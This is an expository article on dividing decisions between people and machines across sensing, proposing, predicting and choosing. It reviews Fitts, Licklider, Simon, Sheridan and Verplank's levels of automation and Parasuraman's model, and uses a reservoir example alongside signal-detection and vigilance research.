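# Dividing a decision between people and machines: sensing, proposing, predicting and choosing

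## The four stages of a decision

Dividing a decision between people and machines means giving some of the work behind a choice to people and the rest to computers. A flood alarm detects that a river is rising, and an engineer decides how to respond. A route planner lists three ways across a city, and the driver picks one. A hospital program estimates how likely a patient is to return within a month, and a doctor considers that estimate before sending the patient home. Since the 1950s, engineers, psychologists, economists and AI researchers have proposed many such divisions. They disagree mainly about which part of the decision the machine should have. "Machine" here means any computer system that does some of the deciding, from an alarm to an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision).

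The division that best fits these proposals splits a decision into four stages. Sensing is gathering information and noticing that a decision is needed. Proposing is generating the alternatives to choose from. Predicting is estimating what would follow from each alternative, with probabilities where possible. Choosing is weighing the predicted outcomes and committing to one alternative. Carrying out that alternative is implementation, which comes after the decision.

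### What each stage takes in and passes on

Sensing uses raw material such as gauge readings, complaints and news to find out whether something needs deciding. The systems engineer Sage (1981), in *Behavioral and Organizational Considerations in the Design of Information Systems and Processes*, adapts a flow chart by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann whose first question is whether the risk is serious if nothing changes. A person who answers no carries on as before and skips the rest of the chart. Whoever does the sensing therefore determines which situations become decisions, and passes on the evidence along with the alert.

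Proposing produces a menu, the set of alternatives that reaches whoever chooses. The psychologist Fischhoff points out in *Human Decision Making*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, that decision makers can choose only between the options they can think of, and that imagination often fails. A menu can also be defined without listing its options. In a mathematical program, which Soelberg describes in *A Critical Review of Theories of Problem Solving and Decision Behavior*, the analyst writes down constraints, and every combination of quantities that satisfies them is an alternative. A formula then scores the combinations. When the formula and the constraints are all linear, a theorem guarantees that the best combination, if there is one, lies at a corner of the permitted region. The program can therefore discard most of the menu without estimating the results of the discarded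 alternatives.

Predicting uses the menu of alternatives and the evidence to produce a set of possible outcomes for each alternative. Soelberg takes three cases from economics. Under certainty, each alternative has one known outcome. Under risk, it has several, each with a known probability. Under uncertainty, the forecaster can name the outcomes but has no grounds for saying how likely they are.

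Choosing requires those forecasts and also weights, which are numbers stating how much each kind of outcome counts and which no forecast contains. Herbert Simon, the political scientist and economist, made a similar distinction between factual premises and value premises. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, repeats his example of a park foreman, who chooses among tasks such as cutting grass, planting and mending roads. The foreman's facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs, and his values are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation that law and custom set for the park. Simon still held to the distinction in 1983. In a passage that Spender (2024) quotes in *Simon and Knight*, he says that reasoning about action must start from a set of "should's" and a set of "is's", and that trying to prove either by logic only leads back to more of them. Different evidence therefore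 corrects different stages. For example, a longer record of past storms can improve the estimated probability of a storm, but it cannot settle how much a flooded farm counts against a cracked dam.

Fischhoff notes that an insight at one stage often leads people to go back and revise another, so they do not go through the stages in order. Some critics doubt that the stages can be separated at all.

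### The expected-value rule

The standard way of joining the pieces is the expected-value rule. For each alternative, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. Then take the alternative with the highest total. If M is the menu, a an alternative on it and o an outcome:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o), summed over all outcomes o

Choose the a in M for which EV(a) is highest.

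P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if someone takes alternative a, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. When the outcomes are costs, the best alternative is the one with the lowest total.

Proposing supplies M. Predicting supplies the outcomes and their probabilities. Choosing supplies V, where the weights enter, and the instruction to take the highest total. Sensing has no symbol in the formula, but it determines whether anyone does the sum and what evidence the probabilities rest on. *Making Choices Rational* (Meyer and Werner, 2024) quotes the organisation theorist James March, who listed the same three ingredients. In its most elaborate form, he wrote, the rational model assumes that the decision maker knows all the alternatives, the probabilities of each alternative's consequences, and the value of each consequence.

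The words "given each alternative" matter, as a puzzle in Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding Human Decision Making*, shows. A gambler can bet on either of two horses, Lame Runner or Ate the Wrong Stuff, and one of the two will win. A bet on Lame Runner brings 50 if that horse wins and loses 5 if it does not. A bet on Ate the Wrong Stuff brings 45 or loses 6. In a table with the columns "my horse wins" and "my horse loses", Lame Runner has the better result in both columns, so it looks like the better bet whatever the odds. But "my horse wins" is a different event for each bet, with a different probability. If the columns instead state which horse wins, the better bet depends on the odds, and it is Ate the Wrong Stuff when that horse's chance of winning is above 56/106, about 0.53. (Pomerol and Adam print 50/106, which is the threshold for Lame Runner.) The gambler's mistake in the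 first table is in how the predictions are set out, not in the arithmetic of choosing.

### A reservoir before a storm

An invented example illustrates the stages. The water behind a dam is rising, and the operator's forecast gives a 0.3 chance of a storm. The operator can hold the water, release part of it, or release as much as the gates allow. Holding the water causes no damage if the weather stays dry, but 100 units of damage to the dam if the storm comes. A partial release causes 10 units of damage downstream in either case, plus 20 units to the dam if the storm comes. A full release causes 25 units of damage downstream in either case and keeps the dam safe.

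| Alternative | Cost without a storm (0.7) | Cost with a storm (0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Partial release | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| Full release | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Partial release is best, at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16. A fault in any single stage is enough to prevent this choice.

Suppose the operator never notices the rise. Nobody lists the options or consults a forecast, and the water stays where it is. The expected cost is 30, the same as if someone had chosen to hold.

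Suppose instead that the operator notices, but nobody proposes a partial release. The two remaining options have expected costs of 30 and 25, and full release has the lower. The forecast, the weights and the sum are all correct, so an auditor who checked them would find no error, even though the partial release that nobody proposed would have been better.

A bad forecast does harm in a different way, by making the wrong option look best. If the forecaster puts the chance of a storm at 0.1, holding appears to cost 10, partial release 12 and full release 25. The operator therefore holds, at a true expected cost of 30. The size of the forecaster's error is a poor guide to the harm, however. Partial release is the best choice for any storm probability between 0.125 and 0.75, so a forecast of 0.6, twice the true figure, would have done no harm. The estimate of 0.1 is closer to the truth but does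 harm because it falls below 0.125, where holding appears to be the best choice.

The choice also changes only if the weight given to downstream damage falls below 0.4 times its proper value or rises above 2.4 times that value. An operator who halved or doubled the weight would still release part of the water. An operator who ignored downstream damage altogether would calculate costs of 30 for holding, 6 for a partial release and 0 for a full one, and would choose the full release, although its true expected cost is 25.

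The choice can also differ when the numbers are the same, because people can combine them using different rules. Pomerol and Adam mention a rule for people who distrust their probabilities, which is to choose the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad. At the reservoir, the worst outcomes cost 100, 30 and 25, so this rule favours full release, at 25. That is not a mistake if the forecast is worthless, but if the forecast is good, ignoring it raises the operator's expected cost by 9.

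An investigator cannot tell which stage failed from the operator's action alone. An operator who holds the water may have missed the rise or relied on a bad forecast, and the expected loss is 30 either way. One who orders a full release may have had a short menu or no weights, and the loss is 25 in both cases. The investigator also needs a record of what the operator noticed, which alternatives were on the menu, what the forecaster estimated and how the operator valued the outcomes.

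The weather afterwards is no better a guide to whether the operator decided well. The storm fails to arrive seven times in ten. When that happens, an operator who released part of the water has done 10 of damage for no benefit, while one who never noticed the rise has lost nothing. Pomerol and Adam credit the statistician Leonard Savage with making clear that a sound decision can end in disaster while a careless one succeeds. His 1954 theory separates what a person controls (actions) from what he does not (events). They add that this separation is a simplification, since some actions change the events themselves, as when a firm changes a price and provokes its competitors. Releasing water does not cause a storm, so the reservoir table uses the same probability in all three rows.

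### Where the division comes from

Mid-twentieth-century formal decision theory took the alternatives as given, without explaining how they arose or what prompted a person to consider them. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* described the theory's "economic man" as having ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate which of his available alternatives ranks highest.

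The statistician Bross (1953), in *Design for decision*, divided what remained into three components. A prediction system estimates what may happen, a value system rates the possible results, and a criterion combines the two to pick an action. Separating the value system from the criterion fits the reservoir example, where the operator could keep every cost the same and still choose differently by considering only the worst case. None of the three components covers finding alternatives or recognizing that a decision is due.

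Simon had already set out part of a longer list in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Meyer and Werner quote the book's three steps: list all the alternative strategies, determine the consequences of each, and compare the sets of consequences. Pomerol and Adam present these alongside three older questions from the philosopher John Dewey: what is the problem, what are the possible actions, and which one is best? Simon's list has a separate step for working out the consequences of each alternative, which Dewey's questions lack, but it omits Dewey's first step of identifying the problem.

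In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon, who expected computers to take over much of managers' work, treated the steps before a choice as part of the decision. He named three activities. Intelligence, in the military sense, is searching the surroundings for occasions that call for a decision. Design is inventing, developing and analysing possible courses of action. Choice is selecting one of them. By 1977, as Pomerol and Adam recount, he had added a fourth, review, which is looking back at past choices.

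| Stage | Simon, 1947 | Bross, 1953 | Simon, 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | none | none | intelligence |
| Proposing | list the strategies | none | design |
| Predicting | determine the consequences | prediction system | design |
| Choosing | compare the consequences | value system and criterion | choice |

The 1960 list includes prediction under design, since analysing a course of action includes working out where it leads. Soelberg read the term the same way and put both the search for alternatives and the estimation of consequences under "decision design". Combining them does little harm when a manager thinks alone, because the same person invents an option and imagines its results. It becomes awkward when a computer is involved, because an engineer who assigns "design" to a machine gives it both tasks. At the reservoir these are separate powers, since listing the gate settings determines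 whether partial release is among the operator's options, while forecasting affects how likely a storm looks.

Other authors divide decisions differently. In Fischhoff's four steps, the decision maker first identifies the options, then names their consequences and judges how attractive they are, then assesses how likely those consequences are, and finally integrates everything into a choice. The second step mixes part of predicting (what might happen) with part of choosing (how good or bad it would be). Soelberg observed that classical economic theory did not normally separate these two either. Separating them is useful when the forecaster and the decision maker are different parties, since a hydrologist may know a great deal about floods but have no authority to decide whose land should be flooded.

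### Where the decision ends

Choosing ends with a commitment, and implementation follows. Simon opened his account of administration with this distinction. According to study notes from Kharagpur College (2020), he held that every administrative activity involves both "deciding" and "doing", and that earlier theorists had paid too little attention to deciding. Sage's seven steps for systems engineers also separate the two, with evaluation and selection in the sixth step and the work itself in the seventh, but they put the commitment of resources in the seventh step too. At the reservoir, the operator commits by ordering the gates opened, and everything after that order is implementation.

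Faults in implementation can hide faults in the decision. Suppose the operator orders a full release because the menu has no better option, and the gates jam partway, at the setting for a partial release. The jam lowers the expected cost from 25 to 16, but it doesn't make the operator's decision any better.

Carrying out a decision also raises further decisions, such as how fast to open the gates or whether to warn the farms first, and each of these has its own sensing, proposing, predicting and choosing. A machine may make a decision or carry it out. A motor that opens the gates on the operator's order takes no part in the decision. If a program detects the rise, lists the possible releases, forecasts the storm and issues the order, it has made the whole decision, even if a person then turns the wheel to open the gates.

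## Schemes for dividing the stages, 1951 to 2000

### The Fitts list

The best-known early scheme came from air traffic control. Around 1950, aircraft bound for a busy American airport sometimes waited hours to land because they all had to use the same runway. The Air Navigation Development Board was planning a new US control system and paid for a study by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Fitts, Henneman and colleagues considered four arrangements. Equipment could do everything, leaving people only to build and maintain it. People could watch automatic equipment and take over when it failed. Machines could do most of the work while people did the planning and deciding. Finally, controllers could keep the critical tasks they already had, with better displays and computers to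 help them.

The psychologists compared people with the machines of 1951 to find out which arrangement was most promising. They listed six things that people did better and five that machines did better, a comparison now known as the Fitts list. Most entries relate to one stage more than the others, although the psychologists did not sort them by stage.

| Stage | People do better | Machines do better |
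|---|---|---|
| Sensing | detecting faint light or sound; perceiving patterns | storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Proposing | improvising | none |
| Predicting | reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule | reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Choosing | exercising judgment | none |
| Implementation | none | responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Any stage | recalling relevant facts after a long time | repeating routine tasks; doing many things at once |

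Some entries rested on measurements. The eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft by instruments, and an automatic pilot would have responded much sooner. Others were closer to common observation. A driver recognises his own car from any angle, dusty or clean, which no instrument of the time could do. A person might try many more kinds of solution than a machine, which would try only those its designer had planned. Fitts and his co-authors admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion, and that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later.

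The psychologists explained the list's entry for judgment mainly as memory. An experienced controller facing a new kind of emergency draws on similar ones he has seen. This helps with proposing and predicting as much as with choosing, so the entry is less about choosing than its name suggests. Neither side of the list covers how to weigh one outcome against another. The psychologists decided that themselves when they put safety first and full use of the runway second.

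Their advice on sensing was more complicated than the list, because people are good at picking up a faint signal but bad at waiting for a rare one. Citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, Fitts and colleagues warned that people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who has stopped following the traffic also cannot take over sensibly when the equipment fails, because he needs to know where the aircraft were just before the failure. They therefore recommended that machines monitor people, the reverse of the usual proposal, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with men moving the traffic and automatic devices guarding against collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute this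 advice and thought experiments could settle the question.

They recommended that human jobs be active and interesting in themselves, regardless of whether people or machines were better at a task. A designer who followed this advice might leave a controller with work that a machine could do slightly better, to keep the controller alert and in practice.

### Licklider's division of thinking

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) discussed technical and scientific thinking, where the problem itself may still be unclear. At the time, a user had to formulate a problem completely before a computer could work on it. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week gets a sheet of paper 20 feet long, full of numbers that only suggest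 what to simulate next. Licklider wanted people and computers to work on a problem together while its formulation was still changing.

His evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He searched for information, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understood speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the results to a common form. He then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

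He also noticed that he chose what to attempt based more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on his intellectual ability. If working out the consequences of an idea takes days, a researcher may never propose it, so a machine that speeds up predicting can also widen the range of ideas proposed.

Licklider's record is thin evidence. He was its only subject, and he acknowledged that the sample was inadequate. Keeping the record took so much of his time that he cut back the original plan. The 85 per cent figure shows where a computer might save time, but not that the remaining 15 per cent needs a person.

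Licklider nevertheless assigned most of that remainder to people. They would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, simulate, extrapolate and draw the graphs. Of the four stages, people would do most of the proposing and choosing, and machines most of the predicting. He allowed exceptions in both directions. Computers would make "elementary evaluations" of courses of action where there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis, and he noted that SAGE, the US air-defence computer system, already suggested courses of action. People would handle very improbable situations, which together are often too likely to neglect.

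Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had meant to automate fully, in which operators do only the jobs that proved too hard to automate. He did not expect the partnership to last forever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its work. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

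### Simon's forecast and Mintzberg's objection

Licklider thought that programs such as the General Problem Solver, which Simon had written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, might widen what machines could do. Simon drew larger conclusions from such programs in *The New Science of Management Decision*. He separated programmed decisions, such as reordering stock, for which a firm has a definite procedure, from nonprogrammed ones, which are new or badly defined. Computers and mathematical planning methods were already taking over the programmed decisions.

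His argument about the second kind started from the psychological claim that people solve unfamiliar problems by using rules of thumb to search selectively among possibilities. A computer can follow such rules too, and early programs had already used them to prove theorems in logic. Simon concluded that machines could in principle do any part of a manager's thinking, and in 1960 he expected them to be technically capable of any job in an organisation in well under 25 years.

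He expected firms to divide work between people and machines according to relative costs, following the economic principle of comparative advantage, and did not infer that machines would replace everyone. Suppose a machine forecasts ten times as fast as a manager and negotiates twice as fast. If machine time is limited, the firm gains most by having the machine forecast and the manager negotiate, although the machine is better at both. On this view, no stage belongs to people permanently, because the division changes whenever relative costs change.

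Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar who had studied how managers spend their days, objected to Simon's account of intuition. He first took up the question publicly in *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977), after exchanging letters with Simon. Simon saw intuition as a form of recognition, in which an expert sees a familiar pattern and recalls what to do about it. A program could in principle do the same. Mintzberg doubted that this kind of analysis captured intuition. In a 1976 *Harvard Business Review* article, he had suggested that managers grasp a situation as a whole, partly from conversation, gestures and tone of voice, by a process different in kind from step-by-step analysis.

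If Mintzberg was right, a firm could learn little from a theorem-proving program about whether a program could run the firm. The program would have trouble from the sensing stage on, because much of what a manager notices is never recorded in a form a computer could read. Neither Simon nor Mintzberg had strong evidence about management itself. Simon's programs solved well-defined problems, and Mintzberg's 1976 article drew on research into the two halves of the brain that had not studied managers. They disagreed about what a machine could do. Even if Mintzberg had been wrong about that, he could have argued separately that a person ought to run the firm.

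### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

In the 1970s, divers were reaching the greatest depth at which they could work safely, and nobody could yet build a robot able to do an unfamiliar underwater job alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed ways for a person to control a distant vehicle equipped with cameras and mechanical arms. One was supervisory control, in which the person gives instructions, a computer carries them out for a while, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. At their laboratory, an operator could program an arm to unscrew a nut. The computer turned the nut, pulled, and turned again if the force on the arm showed that the nut was still on the bolt.

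In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan wrote that he and Verplank drew up their levels of automation to counter the view, common at the time, that a system was either automated or not. He added that they never meant the levels as a guide to design. The original table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a shortened version, which the table below paraphrases and applies to the reservoir.

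| Level | What the machine does | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out the gate settings and chooses one |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The program lists hold, partial release and full release |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It shows two of the three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends partial release |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It opens the gates once the operator agrees |
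| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It opens the gates in ten minutes unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It opens the gates and reports that it has done so |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It opens the gates and answers if the operator inquires |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It opens the gates and may or may not report it |
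| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It runs the reservoir alone |

At level 2 the machine only proposes alternatives. At level 3 it also drops some of them, so it must first estimate how the alternatives would turn out and compare the results by some standard. It is then predicting and partly choosing, although the person still makes the final selection. For example, a reservoir program that drops the option of a partial release leads even a careful operator to order a full one.

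At level 4 the machine has compared the alternatives and suggested one, and the person only decides whether to accept it. At level 5 the machine also carries out the suggestion if the person approves, but this is implementation and does not increase its share of the decision. The step to level 6 is larger because the machine then acts unless the person stops it. If the operator is asleep or busy, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

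From level 7 upward, the machine commits to a decision without waiting for anyone. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, which affects whether he can correct the machine's next decision. In the 1978 wording, the machine at level 10 also decides whether the job should be done. This is the only level at which it clearly takes over recognising the need for a decision, which is part of sensing.

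The scale is therefore uneven, and predicting has no level of its own. Two programs that recommend a partial release may both be at level 4, although one does much more of the work by forecasting the storm itself, while the other uses a forecast that the operator typed in.

It also describes a fixed arrangement. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) recounts how engineers and psychologists in the 1980s developed adaptive automation, in which the division changes during the work. A computer might take over some of a pilot's tasks when he has too much to do, and return them later. In 1985 Peter Hancock and his colleagues proposed using signals from the body to judge when an operator needed help. Adaptive automation adds another decision, because a person or machine has to recognise when to move the work. Glenn Wilson, one of Hancock's co-authors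 in 2013, points out that this is especially hard in a highly automated cockpit, where the pilot mostly watches and his behaviour shows little about whether he is coping.

### A separate level for each function

A single number also cannot describe a system that gathers data automatically but leaves the choice to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The ten levels of 1978 mainly describe decision and action selection.

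The reservoir could have automatic gauges, a computer that forecasts storms, an operator who decides alone and a motor that opens the gates. In this model the system is high on acquisition, analysis and implementation but low on decision. On the 1978 scale it would be near level 1, which wrongly implies that the machine does almost nothing.

The four functions do not match the four stages one to one. Acquisition is the gathering part of sensing. Analysis includes both working out what the data mean now and predicting what will happen next. Decision and action selection combines proposing with choosing, so proposing has no category of its own, as in Simon's 1960 list. A designer who sets a high level of automation for this function gives the machine control over which options are proposed as well as which one is chosen. Implementation, the fourth function, lies outside the decision.

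Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model for design, and they supplied criteria for picking the levels. The starting point was that automation changes people's work and does not simply remove part of it. The designer first selects a provisional level for each function and asks how it would affect the people involved. In *Designing automation for human use*, an article of the same year, Raja Parasuraman lists four effects to consider:

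- Mental workload is the effort that the job demands. A program that needs constant attention can add to it.
- Situation awareness is the person's grasp of what is happening. An operator who never looks at the gauges may not know how high the water is.
- Complacency is relying on the machine too much, for instance by no longer checking its forecasts.
- Skill degradation is the loss of ability through lack of practice. The Fitts group had already worried that pilots who depended on the autopilot would forget how to fly by hand.

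If a level does badly on these criteria, the designer changes it. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is, how costly a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the parts of the system fit together. The designer might still choose a low level of automation for decisions, even with a very reliable program, if its rare errors could flood a town.

These criteria can conflict. Automating the storm forecast may reduce the operator's workload but also leave him less aware of the weather. The model has no formula for trading one effect against the other, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give each, much as the operator does when choosing a release. Parasuraman called for research to combine this qualitative approach with quantitative models of how people work with automation. Measuring the effects on workload and awareness requires experiments.

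### What the assignments rested on

Two proposals from the early 1960s were narrower. In 1961 the psychologists Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson suggested that people should supply a standard of worth and a computer should apply it to the alternatives. In 1962 the psychologist Ward Edwards proposed a system in which people judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports a hypothesis and a machine combines their judgments into probabilities.

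Most of the work that these schemes left to people was left to them because machines could not yet do it. Fitts and colleagues assigned perception, improvisation and induction to people after comparing people with "present-day machines". Licklider had people set the goals and criteria during an interim period that he expected to end. Mintzberg's defence of intuition also concerned what a program could reproduce. Such assignments no longer hold once somebody builds a machine that can do the job, and several have already lapsed. For example, machines now routinely recognise cars from any angle.

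Some assignments were based on human weaknesses, which do not disappear when machines improve. The Fitts group gave safety checks to machines because people lose concentration, and Edwards gave machines the task of combining evidence because he thought people did it badly. Parasuraman and colleagues could recommend leaving work with a person even where a machine did it well, if the person would otherwise lose the skill or awareness needed if the machine broke down.

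None of the schemes gave people the final choice on the ground that they had a right to it or would have to answer for the result. The rule that jobs should be active and interesting is partly about what people are owed, but it was defended mainly as a way to keep operators efficient. Yntema and Torgerson came closest to a principle about who ought to decide, since their computer had no standard of worth until a person gave it one. But a person could supply that standard once and never see the decisions that followed.

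| Scheme | Sensing | Proposing | Predicting | Choosing | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitts and colleagues, 1951 | people perceive; machines check for breaches of safety rules | people | people infer rules; machines calculate | people, within limits that machines enforce | abilities of people and of 1951 machines |
| Licklider, 1960 | people ask the questions; machines retrieve data | mainly people | mainly machines | people, with elementary evaluations by machines | what machines could do in the interim |
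| Simon, 1960 | either | either | either | either | relative cost, once machines can do every job |
| Yntema and Torgerson, 1961 | outside the scheme | outside the scheme | outside the scheme | people supply the standard; machines apply it | machines have no standard of worth of their own |
| Edwards, 1962 | outside the scheme | outside the scheme | people judge the evidence; machines combine the judgments | outside the scheme | people's weakness at combining evidence |
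| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | people, until level 10 | machines from level 2 | no separate level | shared from level 3; machines from level 6, subject there to a veto | none: the levels describe possible designs |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 2000 | any level | no level separate from choosing | any level, as part of analysis | any level | effects on people, then reliability and the cost of errors |

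## Sensing: who notices that a decision is needed

Fitts and colleagues wanted people to do the perceiving and machines to check for breaches of safety rules. The early signs of a problem are usually ambiguous in either case. A rising gauge at the reservoir may mean a flood or an hour of rain. Operators and programs both need a rule for how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

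Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to perception in the 1950s, sorts the results of a rule for raising an alarm into four kinds. An alarm is a hit if there is a real problem and a false alarm if there is none. Silence is a miss if there is a real problem and a correct rejection if there is none.

Suppose a program at the dam combines its gauge readings into one score. The scores average 0 on ordinary days and 2 on dangerous days. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the curves overlap and a score of 1 could come from either kind of day. The program sounds the alarm whenever the score is above a threshold set by an engineer.

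| Threshold | Dangerous days with an alarm (hits) | Ordinary days with an alarm (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. To reduce both, the engineer has to separate the two kinds of day better, for instance by adding gauges. If dangerous days then averaged 3, a threshold of 1.5 would give 93% hits and 7% false alarms. The theory's measure of separation, d′, is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The new gauges would raise it from 2 to 3.

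Human watchers also have a sensitivity and a threshold. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research for the design of tank crews' work, explains that people may miss a signal because they cannot make it out or because they are reluctant to report anything doubtful. The hit rate alone does not show which reason applies, so an investigator also needs the false-alarm rate.

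The best threshold depends on how common real problems are and on what each error costs. Counting only the costs of the two errors, the rule is:

Sound the alarm if L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the score is on a dangerous day than on an ordinary one. The other terms are p, the share of days that are dangerous, F, the harm from a false alarm, and M, the harm from a miss. If one day in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right-hand side equals 1 and the best threshold is a score of 1, where the two curves cross. If a miss does only 100 times as much harm, the right-hand side is about 10 and the best threshold rises to about 2.15. The program then misses 56% of dangerous days, even though the engineer has set it correctly.

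F and M are weights, and setting weights is part of choosing. An engineer who sets the threshold therefore does some of the choosing in advance, and the operator on duty may never see the numbers.

### When real cases are rare

Take an alarm that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and suppose that one case in 1,000 is real. In 100,000 cases the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
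|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not real | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2%. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. An alarm is 0.99/0.05 = 19.8 times as likely in a real case as in any other. That is strong evidence, but the odds before the alarm were 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 19.8 raises them to about 1 to 50.

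A higher hit rate would hardly help, because catching every real case would add only one real alarm to the 99. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Testing every flagged case again with the same accuracy would also help. It would keep 98 of the real cases and 250 of the false ones, so 28% of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, which they wouldn't if the same faulty gauge fed both.

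Whoever answers the original alarm has to investigate about 51 cases to find a real one. A person who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98 times in 100 but would miss every problem the machine had caught. Experiments suggest that rarity also affects people who are trying to do the job properly. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on keeping watch, describes a 1969 experiment in which Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun asked people to spot a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The larger disk appeared in between 2% and 36% of the rows. When it was rarer, people reported it less readily, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms. The National Academies cite several studies in which people who practised with rare signals did worse later, even after the signals became common.

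The people in these experiments were watching displays rather than answering alarms. But someone who works through 51 alarms is also looking for a rare signal, so the machine's false alarms may make him less likely to recognise the real case.

### The case for machine sensing

In the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate.

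Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test that Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, advancing the same distance every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to the National Academies. The break restored it fully. Mackworth also had some participants wait for a telephone message during the two-hour watch. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came and encouraged them to try harder. He told another group that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect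 more signals, but this made no difference.

Later experiments confirmed the decline many times. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to just over 50%. People were missing many signals from the start, which is as good an argument for machine sensing as the decline itself. But the decline does not appear in every task. In a two-hour monitoring experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men watched displays with 4, 8 or 16 targets. Only those with 16 targets responded more slowly as time passed.

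Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at watching for signals over time. In experiments published in 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became stricter about what they would report, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that watchers became less able to tell a signal from the background. That same year, Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested that people sometimes stop attending to the display altogether. *The vigilance decrement* points out that such lapses are hard to tell apart from the other two effects, since a daydreaming watcher produces neither hits nor false alarms. The remedy depends on the explanation, because brighter signals help a watcher who cannot make them out but do little for one who is looking away.

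A machine that watches continuously avoids the problem whatever its cause, and its threshold stays where the engineer set it. But somebody still has to notice when the machine fails. According to the National Academies, Raja Parasuraman observed that the difficulties of keeping watch return when an automated system malfunctions or something unusual happens. If the machine is reliable, its failures will be much rarer than Mackworth's skips, so it will be harder to stay alert for them.

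### People perceive and a formula combines

A 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn reversed this assignment. People examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that doctors could not then treat, and a formula turned their observations into a prediction. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) recount in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that pathologists rated each slide on nine features they thought relevant to the severity of the disease, and also rated its overall severity. Einhorn developed formulas that related the nine ratings to how long patients survived, and then tested them. The simplest formula of this kind multiplies each rating by a fixed number and adds up the products.

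According to University of Minnesota lecture notes, there were 193 patients, all of whom died of the disease. The pathologists' overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. The formula used only the pathologists' own ratings of the features, yet its results had a modest but statistically significant relation to survival. The pathologists had therefore seen something useful on the slides and lost it when they combined their observations into one judgment. They also had more information than the formula, since a slide shows more than nine numbers can record.

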